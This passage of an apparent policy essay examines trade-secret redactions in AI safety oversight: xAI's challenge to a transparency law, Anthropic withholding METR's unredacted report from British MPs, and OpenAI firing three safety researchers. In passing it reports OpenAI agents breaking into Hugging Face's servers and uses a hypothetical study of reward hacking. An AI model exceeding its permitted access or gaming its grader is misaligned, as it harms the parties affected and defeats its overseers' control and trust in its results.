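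xAI also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to publish information. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this argument would succeed, although he did not think it likely. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI on this point could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while a ruling on property would probably threaten them less. A company can object to compelled speech even if the information is not secret. The strongest reply to Hattingh therefore has a limit, since exempting trade secrets helps to protect a law from property claims but would not save it from a sweeping decision about speech.

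### Designing a better exemption

Judge Bernal wanted xAI to explain what made its data special. Legislators could require the same explanation whenever a company redacts a document. If a law required disclosure of the hypothetical study of reward hacking, the company would then have to list the tasks, the grader's instructions and the optimiser settings separately and explain what a rival could do with each, rather than write only that it had removed "proprietary training details". It would struggle to give a convincing reason for withholding the cheating rates.

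A company whose AI agents run thousands of experiments would not have time to explain every item from all of them, but it could do so for the few reports that a law requires. Governments already check trade-secret claims in other industries. Hattingh notes that companies may have to defend such claims about hazardous chemicals under federal rules, and that members of the public can petition for a challenge.

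The regulator should also receive the unredacted copy without having to ask, so that it can check redactions at random before anyone has evidence of abuse. Suppose it examined 20 of a company's 200 redactions and found six unjustified. It could estimate that about 60 of the 200 were unjustified, though such a small sample could be well off, and it would have good reason to examine the rest. The regulator would need staff who understood how companies train models, or it would have to accept whatever explanation the company gave.

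A government archive of AI companies' secrets would attract spies, so officials could read the originals of the most sensitive documents on the company's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend publishing general or redacted summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

None of these measures would make the secret public, even after it had lost its commercial value. SB 53's five-year limit only sets how long the company must keep the original. After that, the company may delete it, and outsiders might never learn what it said. An expiry date on the secrecy would require the company to publish the text by a certain day unless it could give a fresh reason for withholding it.

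A cautious limit on secrecy for most training details would be eighteen months after a model's release, given how quickly open models catch up with the leading ones. Weights, security arrangements and information that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret for longer. Charnock and colleagues suggest a modest version of delayed disclosure, in which a developer first tells regulators how an internal model is related to its public ones, then publishes this after a short delay.

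Florida's public-records law offers a partial precedent from outside AI. State legislators must periodically review each exemption from the law, and in 2026 they updated its treatment of trade secrets held by government agencies (Berkey, 2026, *Senate Bill 7026 (2026)*). But they review the exemption as a whole, so a single company's secret does not expire.

The Monsanto decision should help legislators defend an expiry date that they set before companies write their reports, because companies will know the terms in advance. Companies may respond by putting less in the reports. To prevent this, legislators would have to specify what a report must contain, including the evidence behind its main safety claims.

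## How trade-secret claims have limited scrutiny

When British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment, they had no equivalent of SB 53 to rely on and could only make the request by letter. Nine days earlier, on 18 November, their Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's controls on advanced AI, including in statutory powers to examine models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and protection for whistleblowers.

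### The committee's exchange with Anthropic

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November and set a deadline of 4 December. He asked for the basis of each redaction and for either the full report or the missing material in some other form. The missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what was holding research back, and projections of future models' results. Anthropic had received the complete text on 22 October, so its staff had presumably settled on a reason for each cut long before Byrne wrote.

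Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. Byrne had asked about each redaction, and White gave the same reason for all of them, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and added that Anthropic was continuing to assess this trade-off.

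The explanation supports only part of the refusal. Publishing the report would give other developers information that could speed up their work, but the committee's eleven MPs do not train AI models. Showing them the report in confidence would help a rival only if someone leaked it or the committee published it. White may have feared this but did not say so. White also wrote that Anthropic was "not able" to provide the material, but did not mention any law or contract that prevented it.

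In fairness to White, the first request may not have offered confidentiality. Commons committees usually publish the evidence they receive, and Faisal doesn't mention a promise to keep the report private. But the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from publication, but replied that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee undertaking essential scrutiny".

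Byrne also summarised White's reason as a worry about what would happen if the material were "disclosed publicly", a condition White had not stated. If Anthropic accepts this summary, its stated reason no longer applies to the committee, and if not, it will need to explain what it fears would happen if only the MPs saw the material.

He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". The letter does not establish that. White cited Dario Amodei's call for companies to "pace the frontier" and his proposal for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and someone who sincerely wanted the industry to slow down would also want to keep faster methods away from rivals.

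As of 5 December, Anthropic had not publicly answered the second letter, and it had six days left.

### The case for refusing even in confidence

Anthropic could sue METR for breaking their contract, but it could not sue an MP who revealed the material in a Commons debate, because parliamentary privilege protects what members say there. In December 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. That committee had never promised Facebook secrecy, whereas Byrne is offering it to Anthropic, but a committee's promise is hard to enforce.

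Confidential disclosure would also add many readers. The eleven members come from three parties, and they would probably need clerks and technical advisers to interpret measurements from a training run. If that made fifteen readers in all, each with the 1% yearly chance of a leak used in earlier examples, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% a year. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of the data it saw, which included the computing power used in each area of training. A reader could remember a figure like that. Faisal reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, so an early look at the forecasts of a future model's results might also help someone trade its shares.

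Other legislatures might then ask for the report too. Mowshowitz has already endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A company that had shown the report to one legislature would find it awkward to refuse others, including those of countries it trusts less than Britain.

These are good reasons to limit access, but Anthropic could address most of them without refusing everyone. It could let three MPs and one adviser read the report on its own computers, which in the example would cut the risk of a leak to about 4%. It could let the committee read the report later, since October's data would be less useful to a rival by the spring. Or it could show the report to the British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff would tell the MPs whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute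 but did not propose this.

Anthropic's relationship with a leading British AI safety institute has had limits. In September, the company declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to trade secrets, but the refusal makes the institute a less obvious substitute for the committee than White's letter might suggest.

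### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors get much of their information from talking to staff, so a company's secrecy rules can limit scrutiny even when no documents are redacted. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, publicly disagreed over the scope of the company's secrecy rules.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the dismissals on 1 October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described an internal investigation and cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's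 *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

OpenAI responded on 9 October. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not identify the policies or the information.

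Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The Associated Press reported no separate allegation against Wang.

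OpenAI may have had a sound reason. A company that gives outsiders access has to control what they receive, and it cannot do so if each employee decides independently. METR also works with Anthropic, and the people Balesni dealt with at other companies presumably worked for competitors. He may have removed every detail he thought sensitive and still left in one that would help a competitor, because a researcher who works on monitoring may not know which facts about training a competitor lacks. An employer can reasonably want someone else to decide what to share, and can dismiss people who ignore a clear instruction to leave that decision to others.

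METR was at OpenAI to find out what had gone wrong, and investigators are unlikely to find out much if they hear only what managers have approved. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI dismissed him over conversations with an evaluator it had asked him to talk to, without telling him which conversations broke a rule. He may have left something out, and he may not know what the company's investigators found.

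The public facts do not establish OpenAI's motive. They are consistent with a serious leak, an honest misunderstanding about what METR was allowed to hear, or a decision to get rid of troublesome staff. They are also consistent with a mixture of these, since a manager who finds someone irritating may enforce a rule he would otherwise have overlooked. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, which is some evidence that it did not want to end outside scrutiny, though it could still have wanted scrutiny on narrower terms.

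The researchers also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier. This claim does not depend on motive, and it is plausible. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not what they did, cannot tell which answers to an assessor are safe. It is easier to say less, and nobody will discipline the employee for half answering a question. SB 53 protects certain staff who report to California's attorney general, but it probably would not protect a candid conversation with METR.

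Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three employees, it could reduce any chilling effect by publishing examples of what staff may and may not tell an assessor. So far, the evidence for a chilling effect is the word of people who had just left and had a grievance. The assessors who arrived in November could provide better evidence by reporting, without naming anyone, whether staff are less willing to talk to them than they were to METR in August.

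### How confidentiality has hidden hazards before

Ezell and Bucknall's 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, describes four ways a company can keep others from understanding a risk. It draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

A developer can influence what research people do and how they do it, which Ezell and Bucknall call information generation. In a hypothetical study of reward hacking, for example, the developer could stop testing after 1,000 steps because it suspected that cheating would return later, so it would have no bad result to hide. Information visibility is control over who sees the results, inside and outside the company. It includes redactions and rules about what employees may tell an assessor.

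A company can also influence how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it, which is called perceived credibility. It might publish an assessor's conclusion without the supporting data, then let critics dismiss the conclusion as unsupported. (Anthropic has done nearly the opposite by broadly agreeing with METR.) The remaining practice concerns information acknowledgment, where a company avoids acknowledging a risk or acknowledges it only in part. In at least a mild example, Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, though Brinsa reports that it privately thought it plausible that AI had.

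Trade secrecy mainly affects what outsiders can see. Even if the committee receives every missing page, it will learn only what METR investigated and what Anthropic let METR see. Ezell and Bucknall therefore propose seven kinds of remedy that go beyond weakening confidentiality, including requiring companies to run certain experiments, moving risk assessment outside the company, and protecting people who report risks. They also suggest expanding legal privileges. A company might be more willing to look for its own failures, for instance, if it could study them without giving plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit.

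Confidentiality hid part of the hazard of Zyprexa, a schizophrenia drug. Patients sued its maker, Eli Lilly, claiming that the drug had caused diabetes. Lilly gave their lawyers internal documents under a court order that protected trade secrets and other confidential material. In 2005, the company agreed to pay about $700 million to settle some 8,000 claims, and the documents stayed secret. The following year, The New York Times obtained leaked copies and reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar for a decade. Lilly said the documents gave a misleading picture, and a federal judge ordered the people who had leaked them to return their copies. The American drug regulator had required a warning about blood sugar in 2003, so doctors knew something of the danger, but they had been prescribing the drug without much of what the company knew.

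The patients' lawyers and expert witnesses had read the documents but could not warn anyone. Confidential review in AI has the same serious problem, because a reviewer's knowledge protects the public only if the reviewer can act on it. METR was in a much better position than those lawyers because it could tell the public that important evidence was missing. If the MPs read the report in confidence, they would need a similar right to say whether the evidence had satisfied them.

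Anthropic has a stronger case for secrecy than Lilly had. A rival drug company could not have made Zyprexa from a table of patients' weight gain, so Lilly had a weak claim that secrecy protected its know-how. Evidence about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic might show a rival what to copy. But the public also has a greater need for someone to check what Anthropic keeps secret. Doctors could examine patients taking Zyprexa and universities could run trials, while nobody outside Anthropic can independently measure how quickly its unreleased models are improving.

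### A test for pretext

Lilly's internal documents eventually let outsiders judge its conduct. People who have to judge an AI company's trade-secret claim today can't wait for a leak, but they can look at how the company makes the claim and whom the claim applies to.

A developer with a sound trade-secret claim should be able to justify it item by item. Anthropic did this for the redactions in its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR was able to say that one of its reasons was wrong. A blanket claim cannot be checked this way, which makes it attractive both to companies with something to hide and to companies that are short of time. Some honest claims, however, are hard to justify item by item. METR found some of Anthropic's later redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

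A trade-secret claim should also be weaker when the recipient agrees to keep the information secret. If a developer refuses a committee that offers confidentiality just as it refuses newspapers, it either distrusts the committee or doesn't want to be judged by it. The developer may be right to distrust the committee, but it should then explain why and suggest a safer arrangement.

It also matters whether the secrecy falls mainly on unfavourable evidence. Suppose an assessor's report contains 40 pieces of evidence, 20 reassuring and 20 alarming, and the developer removes 12. If it chose them without regard to how alarming they were, about six would be alarming, and the chance of 11 or more would be roughly one in 1,600. Removing that many alarming pieces would need explaining, but it would not prove bad faith, because the alarming evidence might also be the most technical. Readers cannot count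 the removals of each kind, but an assessor who has seen both versions can do so and publish only the totals.

A company's secrecy claim can also be compared with what it tells its business partners and investors. If it has shown a forecast to a bank or a cloud supplier under an ordinary secrecy agreement, it can hardly claim that the same forecast is too sensitive to show a regulator bound by an equally strict duty. The comparison works only if the information is the same, because an investor may know that a model is improving quickly without knowing how.

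Someone independent should be able to overrule the company. Such an arrangement is weaker evidence of why a company made a past secrecy claim than of whether anyone could find out why. Accepting an outside arbitrator is a risk that a company with a false claim would rather avoid. An assessor's published opinion is a weaker but still useful check. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage "justified on balance" and accurately marked, which shows that a company can make secrecy claims that survive inspection.

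| Question | Anthropic and the committee | OpenAI and the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company justify each item? | No. White gave one reason for all the redactions | No. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies |
| Does secrecy extend to confidential recipients? | Yes for the committee so far, though METR saw the evidence | Possibly. Korbak says the complaint concerned METR, which OpenAI had invited |
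| Does it fall mainly on unfavourable evidence? | Unknown without a count by METR | Unknown, because nobody has described the material |
| Do partners or investors have the same information? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can anyone independent overrule the company? | Nobody has done so or has a clear power to | A court might, if the researchers sued |

### What the test shows about Anthropic

The question about unfavourable evidence is especially hard to answer for Anthropic because the same fact can be bad news for one audience and good news for another. Evidence that AI is rapidly accelerating the company's research would alarm an MP but please an investor, and it would also help a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right that the redacted evidence is stronger than what remains, Anthropic made the public case less alarming by removing it. But the same thing would have happened if Anthropic had simply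 removed whatever a rival could use.

Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence on whether it withheld information to hide bad news. Its August statement left out a private doubt that had no obvious technical value. Yet in November it let METR publish the view that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold in July. A company that mainly wanted to hide bad news would probably have withheld that view first.

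It is also unclear who else has seen the missing material. Anthropic names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, but has not said whether either has read the passages that METR had to leave out. If Accenture has, that would weaken the case for secrecy more than SecureBio's access would, since Accenture sells AI services to many other businesses. The banks that handled the share listing may also have seen forecasts of future models. If they did, Anthropic would have to explain why showing them to bankers was safer than showing them to MPs.

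On the public evidence, Anthropic has a reasonable case against publishing at least some of the material, especially the analysis of what holds its research back. It has not yet made a case against showing the material to the committee. This does not prove that the trade-secret claim is a pretext, because White may have assumed that the committee would publish whatever it received. The reply to Byrne's second letter will be better evidence of the company's motives. An offer of supervised reading would suggest that it was concerned about rivals. That concern would not easily explain a second refusal in the same words, although Anthropic might still be worried about leaks and reluctant to say so to a parliamentary committee.

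### What the test shows about OpenAI

OpenAI's claim is harder to judge because little is known about what the researchers shared. An employer may have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, so OpenAI's public silence is less significant than White's failure to explain each redaction. Its silence towards Korbak is more troubling, if he has described it accurately. He already knows what his own messages said, so OpenAI would not protect a secret by declining to tell him which of them revealed it.

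An independent lawyer could resolve much of the dispute by reviewing the policies in force at the time, the messages to METR and other companies, METR's access agreement, and records of how OpenAI had treated colleagues who shared similar material. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if the messages contained training methods that METR had no permission to see, as would the researchers' account if they contained the kind of information that other staff regularly gave METR without complaint. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could commission this review and publish its conclusion without revealing the messages.
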